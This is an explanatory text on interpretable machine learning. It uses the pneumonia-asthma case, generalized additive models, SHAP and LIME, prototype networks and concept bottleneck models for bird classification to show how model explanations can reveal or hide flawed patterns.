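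The best-known argument for using additive models in medicine goes back to a mid-1990s pneumonia study, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

### The asthma pattern

Researchers in the 1990s wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one set of records, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

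The researchers also tried a rule-learning program, which learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous if the patient stays out of hospital. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than patients without asthma.

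A hospital that used this pattern to decide admissions would send people home because they had asthma. They would then lose the treatment that had made their risk look low.

The neural networks had surely learned the same pattern from the same records, but nobody could see it by inspecting them. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive unusually intensive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which was less accurate but let them change the weight for asthma by hand.

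More testing on hospital records would not have exposed the danger. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored well. In a talk on the same case, Caruana (2017) argues that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

### Fitting a graph for each factor

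Two decades after the original study, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of its datasets. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died, and described each patient with 46 features, from age and blood pressure to findings on a chest X-ray. Their model was a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions, or GA²M:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so E[y] is the probability of death, p. The function g converts this probability to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The baseline β₀ is the same for everybody. Each fⱼ is a graph for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two features together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every graph is a straight line and there are no heat maps.

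The best-known current program for fitting such models is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), part of InterpretML, a free software package that *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes. It works as follows:

1. Every graph starts flat, at zero.
2. The program takes the first feature and fits a very small decision tree to the errors that remain, using only that feature. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the feature's graph.
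3. It does the same for the next feature. After the last one it returns to the first, and it repeats the cycle many times.
4. It then ranks the possible pairs of features by how much of the remaining error each could explain, and fits heat maps for the best pairs.
5. It repeats the fitting on random samples of the data and averages the resulting graphs. The spread between samples gives each graph its error bars.

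The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but people can still read it because all the trees for one feature add up to a single graph. In the pneumonia model, Caruana and colleagues kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, which gave 56 graphs and heat maps in all.

They also fitted a model to a much larger dataset, with 195,901 patients for training and 3,956 features, to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The table gives the AUC of each method on patients it had not seen:

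| Method | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost, a form of boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models did best on pneumonia, though by small margins, and the version with pairs matched boosted trees on the larger task. The table doesn't include a neural network, but in the 1990s the networks beat logistic regression on this pneumonia dataset by about 0.02, so the additive model with pairs probably came close to them.

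### One patient's risk

Suppose a patient, Rosa, is 82, has asthma and is breathing 34 times a minute. The baseline and the value for age below are from the model of Caruana and colleagues, and the other values are invented.

| Term | Contribution in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Baseline, equal to a risk of about 10% | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| 34 breaths a minute | +0.15 |
| Asthma | −0.40 |
| All other terms together | 0.00 |
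| Total | −2.25 |

To turn the total into a probability, the program calculates 1 / (1 + e^2.25), which is 0.095. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is at least 10%, it sends Rosa home.

The table is a built-in explanation. It also shows that without the asthma term, the total would be −1.85, the risk would be 13.6%, and the hospital would admit Rosa.

The same contribution in log-odds can change the probability by different amounts, depending on the patient's predicted risk. Removing the asthma term raises Rosa's risk by about four percentage points, but would raise it by ten for an asthma patient with a predicted risk of 50%.

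### Removing the term

A doctor inspecting the pneumonia model can see from its asthma graph that having asthma lowers a patient's predicted risk. The doctor can set this graph to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. The model's builders centre every graph on an average of zero, so deleting one does not change the average score.

Redrawing the graph requires evidence from outside the dataset. Most of the asthma patients received intensive care, so doctors cannot tell from their records how dangerous pneumonia would have been for them at home. If doctors changed the asthma term to +0.40, Rosa's risk would be 19%. Choosing that number is a medical judgement, and the hospital can record who made it and why.

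Reading the model also revealed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. If so, deleting the asthma term would not fully protect a patient who also had chronic lung disease.

The heart rate graph revealed a different kind of problem. The dataset gave 91% of patients a heart rate of 0 and contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because people had entered 0 whenever the rate was normal. The model's graph still covers the normal range, but no patient's data supports that part.

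Few people would read the whole model for hospital readmission, which has more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues instead sort the terms by how much they contribute to one patient's score, which gives a doctor a quick picture of that patient. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the four largest contributions came from counts of earlier hospital stays. However, a doctor who reads only the top of the list sees the terms that raise the risk most, and would miss one that wrongly lowers it, as asthma did in the pneumonia model.

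### How LIME and SHAP explain an opaque model

If the hospital uses a neural network, it needs a post-hoc method to explain Rosa's score. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, produce attributions.

LIME approximates the network near one patient with a simpler model:

1. A program makes many altered copies of Rosa's record, for instance with a different age or without asthma.
2. It runs the network on every copy and stores the outputs.
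3. It gives more weight to the copies that most resemble Rosa's real record.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted outputs, using a limited number of features that the user has chosen in advance.
5. It reports the weights in the linear model as the explanation.

LIME generates its copies at random, so a second run can give a different explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much explanations changed when numerical values were grouped into bands. With five or more bands, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between repeated runs on the same data, so a user comparing two runs could not have told the effect of the bands from chance. The most important features stayed at the top throughout, and the instability mainly affected lower-ranked features.

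SHAP uses an idea from game theory for dividing a payment among people who earned it together. For any group of features J, the program fixes those features at Rosa's values and fills in the others with values from other patients, whether or not those values are plausible alongside Rosa's. It then averages the model's outputs to get v(J). This is the average prediction for all patients if J is empty, and Rosa's own prediction if J contains every feature.

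The program then adds features to the group one at a time and records how much each changes the average. The change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the credit of feature j when there are d features:

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

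The sum runs over every group J that does not contain j, and |J| is the number of features in the group. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in J come before j. The credits add up to Rosa's prediction minus the average prediction.

### Where SHAP matches the model

On a purely additive model, with single-feature graphs and no pairs, SHAP recovers the graphs. When asthma joins a group of fixed features, only the asthma term changes. It goes from its average over all patients to its value for Rosa:

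v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) = fⱼ(xⱼ) − E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)]

This difference is the same whichever features are already in the group, and the fractions in the SHAP formula add up to 1, so the credit for each feature is its term minus the term's average. If the builders centred the graphs on zero, SHAP gives Rosa's asthma a credit of −0.40, the same number as in the model. This holds as long as the program explains the log-odds and not the probability.

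When features interact, a feature's SHAP value can differ from the effect of changing that feature. Suppose an alarm outputs 1 if a patient has both a fever and low blood pressure, and 0 otherwise. SHAP compares a patient who has both with one who has neither. If it adds fever first, the output stays at 0, so fever gets no credit. If it adds fever second, the output rises from 0 to 1, so fever gets a credit of 1. SHAP averages the two and gives fever 0.5, and blood pressure also gets 0.5. But bringing down the fever alone would change the output from 1 to 0.

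A second alarm goes off if the patient has either a fever or low blood pressure. Fever now gets a credit of 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, so SHAP again gives each feature 0.5. The two alarms have the same output and the same SHAP explanation for this patient, but bringing down the fever alone would turn off only the first alarm.

SHAP's credits depend on the baseline. If each feature is present in half of all patients, independently of the other, and SHAP compares the patient with the average, each feature gets a credit of 0.375 for the first alarm and 0.125 for the second. The credits now differ between the alarms, but a reader still can't tell from them what would happen if the fever went away. SHAP therefore fails Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition here, which is that an explanation should predict the effect of changing a named variable.

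An additive model with a heat map for the two features can represent the first alarm exactly. With the same patients, its baseline would be 0.25. For someone with both features, the two graphs and the heat map would each add 0.25, for a total of 1. For someone with only the feature other than fever, that feature's graph would add 0.25, while the fever graph and the heat map would each subtract 0.25, for a total of 0. The reader has to consult all three terms. If the alarm needed three features at once, heat maps for pairs of features could not represent it exactly.

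### When a post-hoc explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues ask in general what a person learns from an explanation. Beforehand, the person knows the prediction and perhaps the kind of model that produced it. Many possible models fit that knowledge. The explanation is informative if it rules out enough of them to narrow down what the model might predict in other cases.

They prove that SHAP explanations are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep. Whatever credits Rosa receives, some tree would produce them and still give other patients almost any predictions. The same explanations become informative if the person knows that the tree is shallow. Methods that report how steeply the output changes around a patient are informative if the model's outputs change slowly and smoothly. Methods that report the nearest case with a different outcome are informative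 if there is a known limit on how fast the output can change.

If a doctor knows that a model is purely additive and that asthma contributed −0.40 to Rosa's score, the doctor knows that it contributes −0.40 for every patient with asthma, and can recognise the danger from a single case. If the model could have any form, the doctor can't infer with certainty from a SHAP credit of −0.40 for Rosa how asthma will affect the next patient's score.

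Even so, an engineer who calculated the 1990s networks' SHAP credits for thousands of patients would probably have noticed that asthma usually lowered the predicted risk. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations may not be a big problem for exploring data or debugging code. They worry more about safety-critical and legal uses, where the recipient needs to rely on a single explanation. They suggest that providers also report how stable the model is, which could make the explanation informative.

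### Disagreement between methods

People who use several post-hoc methods often get conflicting answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists, 84% of whom had encountered such disagreements in their daily work. The study also compared six methods on four benchmarks. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable was below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means two methods put the features in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.

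*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) observes that practitioners have little concrete evidence about which of the explanations to trust, if any. The 2022 study called for measures to help people tell reliable explanations from unreliable ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that many of the methods calculate different quantities, so some disagreement between them is expected. It recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, use the same baseline and fill in missing features in the same way, and then measuring how much of the difference comes from approximation. Only the disagreement that remains is a real conflict. These checks help an analyst who has time to investigate, but a patient's family who receives one list of factors has no way to tell from it that another standard method would have produced a different list.

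*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP attributions can also differ between kinds of model that make matching predictions. A hospital could therefore choose among the models in a Rashomon set as well as among methods for explaining them.

This freedom matters most when whoever provides the explanation has an interest in the outcome. Suppose Rosa dies at home and her family sues. The hospital's lawyers could run several methods with several baselines and present the list that ranks asthma lowest. They could do this without lying, since each list would come from a published method. The family's experts could produce a list with asthma at the top, and the court would have no agreed way to choose between the two. With the additive model, both sides would have to start from the same −0.40.

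Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) warn in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* that builders can also make a model whose post-hoc explanations hide a feature it relies on. Günther and colleagues add that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards. A hospital using an additive model could still deceive the court by showing it a different model from the one it used, but an investigator can detect that by running the disclosed model on Rosa's record and comparing the result with the score in the hospital's files.

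### How an additive model can mislead

The graphs in an additive model are most likely to mislead when features are correlated. Suppose that almost every patient with asthma has an inhaler and almost nobody else does. The model needs a total of −0.40 for patients with both, but it can divide this total in many ways:

| Version | Asthma | Inhaler | Total for a patient with both |
|---|---|---|---|
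| First | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.40 |
| Second | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| Third | −1.00 | +0.60 | −0.40 |

All three versions make nearly the same predictions, and each printed table would be faithful to its model. But a reader of the third version might conclude that inhalers are dangerous. If a doctor deletes the asthma term, the second version still lowers the predicted risk for asthma patients by 0.20, while the third raises it by 0.60. Retraining without the asthma feature would not help either, because the model would learn most of the same pattern through the inhaler graph.

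Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model can change the graphs for correlated features. The graphs accurately show how the model makes its predictions, but they describe correlations, not causes.

SHAP has its own difficulty with correlated features. To calculate v(J), the program combines Rosa's values with other patients' values, which creates records of people who have asthma but no inhaler. The network's training data included few such patients, so its output for them may be meaningless.

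In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) explain why better explanations cannot solve this problem. Tests can show that a model's predictions match what happened and that an explanation matches the model, but neither result shows that the model reaches its answer in the way that the world produces the outcome. Their argument concerns opaque models, but the asthma term illustrates it well. The additive model was accurate and the graph was faithful to the model, but asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Doctors could recognise the mistake because they knew about intensive care, which was not among the model's features.

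Graphs can also be too complicated to check against medical knowledge. In the pneumonia model, the risk jumps at ages 67 and 86 and drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance. They think the drop is probably an accident of having few very old patients. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the heat maps in EBMs are often too irregular for practitioners to interpret meaningfully. Koike's alternative restricts every heat map to a single smooth hill or valley. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as an additive model without pairs and approached the accuracy of models with pairs.

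However, when Caruana and colleagues fitted the pneumonia data with smooth curves, accuracy fell close to that of logistic regression. They conclude that some of the jagged detail was probably real. A hospital cannot easily tell which jumps to keep, but it can fit the model to a second set of patients and see which jumps reappear.

### The present cost in accuracy

On the pneumonia data, the readable model was also the most accurate in the comparison. Later studies of tabular data found more mixed results.

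Two studies support Rudin's view that there is no necessary trade-off between accuracy and readability. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model was consistently better. Neural networks tended to do better on larger datasets and those with more features, but this advantage had shrunk over time.

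Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, performed best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently ahead at predicting yes-or-no outcomes such as death or survival.

The newest rankings are less favourable. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a benchmark that its organisers keep up to date, and *TabAbax* (2026) prints the October 2026 standings, with 99 entries and 51 datasets. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a method rated 400 points above another should beat it 91% of the time (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). Because Elo measures how often a method wins, not by how much, the table also gives the average amount by which the best method's error was lower.

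| Method | Elo rating | How much lower the best method's error was |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, an opaque foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, opaque boosted trees | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| CatBoost, opaque boosted trees | 1,400 | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear models | 988 | 33.8% |

Each entry in the table except the foundation model combines several tuned versions. Based on the gap in their ratings, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about 71% of datasets, though the last column suggests that it often wins by a small margin. Without tuning, the EBM was level with LightGBM and XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, but well behind CatBoost. The gap between LightGBM and the tuned EBM was wider for predicting quantities, with ratings of 1,515 and 1,150.

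Foundation models, which learn from many other tables before they see the user's data, have a larger lead over the EBM. Based on these ratings, the best of them should beat it on about 98% of datasets. Readable models have therefore stayed fairly close to boosted trees, but the most accurate opaque models are now well ahead of both.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the data. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on many features acting together. Newer designs may reduce this loss. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model made from smooth curves and pairs of features on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at classification, though the benchmark did not include the newest foundation models.

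They also tested the models on cases unlike those in the training data by removing a region of each dataset before training and then testing on it. On 18 of 22 datasets, their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM. The average difference was statistically significant, although two datasets with very large differences accounted for much of it. The test covered only numerical features and one opaque model, but it is relevant to a hospital whose patients differ from those in the training records.

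None of these benchmarks would penalise a model for the asthma pattern, because they all compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and patients with asthma did die less often in the pneumonia records. Deleting the asthma term would probably make the additive model score slightly worse on such a test, even though it would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit. A hospital choosing between an EBM and a more accurate foundation model therefore needs to know how much of the extra accuracy comes from patterns that its own treatment created. The benchmark score does not measure this, and the foundation model has no list of terms that the hospital's doctors could search for such patterns.

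## Bird classifiers that explain by examples and by named features

The pneumonia model could give each measurement its own graph because age and asthma already mean something to a doctor. A photograph contains only pixels, and a graph for a single pixel would be useless. An image model that explains itself has to turn the pixels into something people can understand before it adds up the evidence.

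An image classifier can explain its decision by comparing patches of a new photograph with patches of training photographs, or by predicting named features, such as wing colour. Researchers have tested both methods on identifying bird species in CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species.

### Matching patches to examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. Rudin was one of its developers. ProtoPNet names a bird in four steps:

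1. An ordinary image-recognition network turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell contains a list of at least 128 numbers that describes one patch of the picture.
2. The program compares every cell with 2,000 stored lists of the same length, ten for each species. These stored lists are the prototypes.
3. For each prototype, the program finds the closest cell and converts the distance into a similarity score.
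4. It multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results for each species and picks the species with the highest total.

The similarity score for a prototype p is:

similarity(p) = max over all cells z of ln[ (‖z − p‖² + 1) / (‖z − p‖² + ε) ]

The program computes the squared distance, ‖z − p‖², by subtracting one list from the other, squaring the differences and adding them up. The constant ε keeps the score finite when the lists are identical. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and identical lists give 9.2.

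In one photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, the similarity to a prototype of that species' head was 3.954, and the similarity to the head of a Brewer's sparrow was 1.447. Suppose the network had only these two prototypes. At the start of training, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for any other:

| Species | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured sparrow | 1 × 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 | 3.23 |
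| Brewer's sparrow | 1 × 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 | −0.53 |

The last stage of training pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on a bird's resemblance to other species. If those weights were exactly zero, the scores would be 3.95 and 1.45, and the clay-coloured sparrow would still rank first.

Each prototype is a list of numbers, which a person can't view as an image. During training, the program replaces each prototype with the list for the nearest patch in a training photograph of the same species, so that it can display that patch. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only a short distance, this replacement does not change predictions that were correct and confident.

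For a red-bellied woodpecker, the program can show that the bird's head matches a head (score 6.499) and its wing matches a wing (score 4.392) in the training photographs. The explanation is built in because the program uses these same scores to calculate the total for the species.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six different image networks and compared each one with the ordinary version of that network. ProtoPNet was more accurate in two cases and less accurate in four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Its accuracy ranged from 76.1% to 80.2%. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but a reader then has three times as many prototypes to examine.

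### Predicting features before the species

A picture of a matching wing doesn't show which feature of the wing matters. The network in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses named features. Its first part estimates 112 yes-or-no features, or concepts, such as whether the wing is red. Its second part predicts the species from these estimates alone, which makes them the "bottleneck" of the title. Developers have since applied the design to text, as in Steerling-8B, a language model that predicts through named concepts.

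For birds, the second part of the concept bottleneck is a weighted sum, so a reader can see how much each feature counts towards each species. The model needs people to label these features, in addition to the photographs and species names that ProtoPNet learns from. The feature labels in CUB contain many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, for example, they recorded black wings for every crow.

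They trained the two parts in three ways:

| Training | Method | Wrong species | Wrong features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The second part learns from the true features | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | The second part learns from the first part's estimates | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | Both parts learn at once | 19.9% | 3.1% |

Joint training minimises the species error plus λ times the feature error. For birds, λ was 0.01, so training put much more weight on getting the species right than on getting the features right. Joint training removed most of the loss in accuracy relative to an ordinary network, which named the wrong species 17.5% of the time.

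Koh and colleagues also tried the post-hoc alternative of looking for the features inside an ordinary network after training it. They got 9.3% of the features wrong, about three times as many as with a bottleneck. Even when this method finds a feature, an engineer may not know how to change that feature alone to see how the prediction changes.

The concept bottlenecks also made fewer errors when the backgrounds changed. The researchers pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background, then shuffled the backgrounds among species for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept bottlenecks. Many species share a feature such as a black wing, so the bottlenecks had learned each feature from birds on many backgrounds.

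### Correcting a feature by hand

Unlike an ordinary network, this one lets a birdwatcher correct a feature it got wrong. If it misses a sparrow's striped chest and names the wrong species, the birdwatcher can change "striped chest" from no to yes, and the second part of the network recalculates the answer.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying the true features from the dataset. Accuracy on birds improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups of features. In a network that grades arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten features reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training gave the best results once all the features were correct, because the second part had learned from true features.

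These simulations assume that the person never makes a mistake and that all birds of a species look alike. Even then, corrections can introduce new errors. When *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) strengthened every feature that the labels listed as present, accuracy on CUB rose from 76.5% to 83.2%. This fixed 61% of the original errors (about 14 per 100 photographs) but made 10% of the originally correct answers wrong (about 8 per 100).

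Real users have had less success with corrections. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) found that corrections lowered the model's accuracy in a study with experts, and in another where laypeople used an accurate model. Corrections helped or did no harm when laypeople used an inaccurate model. Some participants seemed to explore how the model worked before settling on a correction.

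The largest test so far comes from Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. They asked 342 people to tell two species of sparrow apart and 363 others to tell fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. Each model used six features and was right about eight of the ten items that a participant saw. The table shows how often participants were right:

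| Help from the model | Sparrows | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 76% |
| Prediction only | 79% | 81% |
| Prediction and features | 82% | 83% |
| Prediction and features that people could change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the features did not do significantly better overall than people who saw only the prediction. The features did help people resist the model's mistakes about emails, with 68% of answers correct when the model was wrong, compared with 55% among people who saw only the prediction. This difference was only just significant, and the sparrow study found no such difference. By contrast, in the study of apartment prices, people who could read the model corrected its mistakes less.

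In the sparrow study, participants changed 33% of the features the model had got wrong and 5% of those it had got right, so they mostly used the controls as intended. But about a third of them never changed anything. Among the rest, accuracy was 86%, significantly better than with the prediction alone. Those who used the controls may have been more motivated, although leaving out inactive participants made no difference in the email study.

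### Similar to the network but not to a person

ProtoPNet's explanation depends on a person seeing the same resemblance as the network. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) showed how easily people and the network can judge similarity differently.

In their first experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues changed the brightness of pixels in photographs by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for a person to see. A prototype of a bird's head that had matched the head in a photograph now matched the stomach, with an even higher score, and the network still named the right species. They then tried to move any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs, and succeeded for 99.5% of the photographs with one version of ProtoPNet and 93% with another.

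Training the network on altered photographs reduced the success rate to 34% and 27%, but also lowered the network's accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment used JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller. This is much more common than the alteration in the first experiment, which few people would make by accident. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the photographs of half the species and trained ProtoPNet on the mixture. It named 80% to 82% of the birds correctly when the test photographs had the same compression, but only 45% to 50% on the original test photographs, which look almost the same to a person.

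The network had learned to recognise species by traces of image compression, but its explanations still showed matching pairs of bird parts. A hospital could have the same problem if its images of sick and healthy patients came from different machines. Compressing random photographs of every species during training largely solved the problem for the bird network, but an engineer would have to suspect compression before trying this.

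Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, went further with ProtoViT, a newer prototype network. They replaced each prototype in a trained bird classifier with a patch from a car photograph, choosing the one whose numerical representation was closest to the prototype's. After further training, the best version still named 85.7% of the birds correctly, compared with 87.2% before the replacement. Its explanations matched a bird's eye to a headlight and blue feathers to blue paintwork.

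ProtoPNet normally takes its prototypes from the right species, and anybody would notice a headlight among them. Substituting patches from other bird species is more worrying because a user would have much more trouble spotting the change. When Baniecki and Biecek did this with species outside the collection, accuracy was 85.6%. The network needs only the distances between lists of numbers, so good accuracy is no evidence that the displayed pictures make sense.

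### The HIVE study

In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can use such explanations to judge predictions. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, covering ProtoPNet and three other methods. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, they believed 73% of the correct predictions and 54% of the incorrect ones, so the explanations did little to protect them from wrong answers.

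In another task, participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the right one. With ProtoPNet they succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With GradCAM, a post-hoc method that highlights the parts of a photograph that influenced an ordinary network, participants succeeded 71.2% of the time when the network had classified the photograph correctly. When the network was wrong, they did about as well as if they had guessed. Kim and colleagues did not report a matching figure for ProtoPNet.

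Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had no significant relationship with ProtoPNet's scores. This result, from unaltered photographs, supports Hoffmann and colleagues' criticism.

Participants still liked having explanations, even though the explanations often failed to help them. To give them up, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6 percentage points more accurate for a low-risk task such as identifying birds, and 11 points more accurate for a high-risk one such as driving.

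*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE did not show ProtoPNet's reasoning as the network uses it, because it left out the similarity scores. HIVE also asked people for finely graded ratings of vague qualities, which tend to be unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the display because a full explanation, with ten prototypes, heat maps, scores and weights, proved too technical in early trials. The objection weakens the comparison between methods, since each had its own display, but a complete display would still need to be usable.

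### Better prototypes

Later networks choose better examples than ProtoPNet. *Diverse by Design* (2026) examined ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the American goldfinch and found that five showed background and several others showed the same wing pattern. The paper's network, which forces the prototypes to differ and trains them to stay on the bird, reached 81.6% accuracy on CUB. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets users split a prototype that mixes several concepts, such as beaks and feet.

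People are also somewhat better at predicting the newer networks' matches. *DisParQ* (2026) showed participants a prototype and asked which part of a new photograph the model would match to it. They were right 69% of the time with DisParQ's prototypes and 60% with those of PIP-Net, an earlier design.

When a classifier matches two wings, the pictures alone do not show whether colour, shape or texture produced the similarity score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) supplements the built-in explanation with a separate, post-hoc method that explains the prototypes. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, reviewed 53 papers on prototype networks and concluded that the gap between human and computed similarity remains unresolved. They also found no established way to choose the number of prototypes.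 A short list is easier to read, but a longer one can improve accuracy.

### How a named feature can carry hidden information

A concept bottleneck avoids the question of what a match consists of, because it uses named features such as "red wing", which seem to need no interpretation. But its score for a feature is open to concept leakage, meaning the score can carry information other than whether that feature is present. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) calls leakage the most fundamental drawback of models that learn from labelled concepts.

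Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of two invented species, the scarlet finch and the rusty finch. Both have red wings, so the true value of "red wing" is 1 for every bird. The network's estimate is 0.95 for scarlet finches and only 0.75 for rusty finches, because their red is duller. The second part of the network has no other feature to go on:

| Value that the second part receives | Scarlet finch | Rusty finch | Best possible accuracy |
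|---|---|---|---|
| True feature | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Network's estimate | 0.95 | 0.75 | 100%, with a cut-off at 0.85 |
| Estimate rounded to yes or no | 1 | 1 | 50% |

With the unrounded estimates, the network identifies every bird correctly. Scarlet finches and rusty finches both have red wings, and the network tells them apart by the shade of red, which none of the named features describes. Its explanation for a scarlet finch is "red wing: 95%", which would lead a reader to conclude that the bird is a scarlet finch because it has red wings.

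Leakage can also make a correct edit produce a wrong answer. If a birdwatcher sees that a rusty finch's wing is plainly red and raises the estimate from 0.75 to 1, the network will classify the bird as a scarlet finch. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) predicts that corrections will reduce a leaky model's accuracy because they remove the extra information the network was using and leave only what the feature's name means.

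Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained a network to estimate two features, "is a 4" and "is a 5", using pictures that contained no fours or fives. The true answer to both was always no, so the features should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones. However, a second network that received only the two estimates told odd from even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The estimates varied with the shape of each digit, and the second network had learned to use this variation.

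The two networks were trained one after the other, so the first was not optimized to help with the second task, as it would be in joint training. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade the knee X-rays from one feature at a time. The typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the feature, when the models used the feature's true value, and between 0.44 and 0.50 when they used the jointly trained estimate. The lower error is possible only if the estimate contained information beyond the feature.

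Margeloiu and colleagues also used post-hoc methods to find which pixels affected each feature in the bird network. The estimate of the wing's pattern responded to the whole bird, and the estimate of leg colour did not respond to the legs. They caution that these methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. The majority vote on labels may also have contributed to these mismatches. Bogani and colleagues point out that a bird photographed from behind can still have the label "striped breast", which a network can learn to predict only by using other parts of the picture.

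### Closing the leak

The table of finches suggests an obvious fix, which is to pass on only a yes or no for each feature. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose features contained no information about the answer. Accuracy fell from a high level to about 50%, as it should. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that yes-or-no values can still carry a lot of hidden information when a model has many of them, including some that match no real feature.

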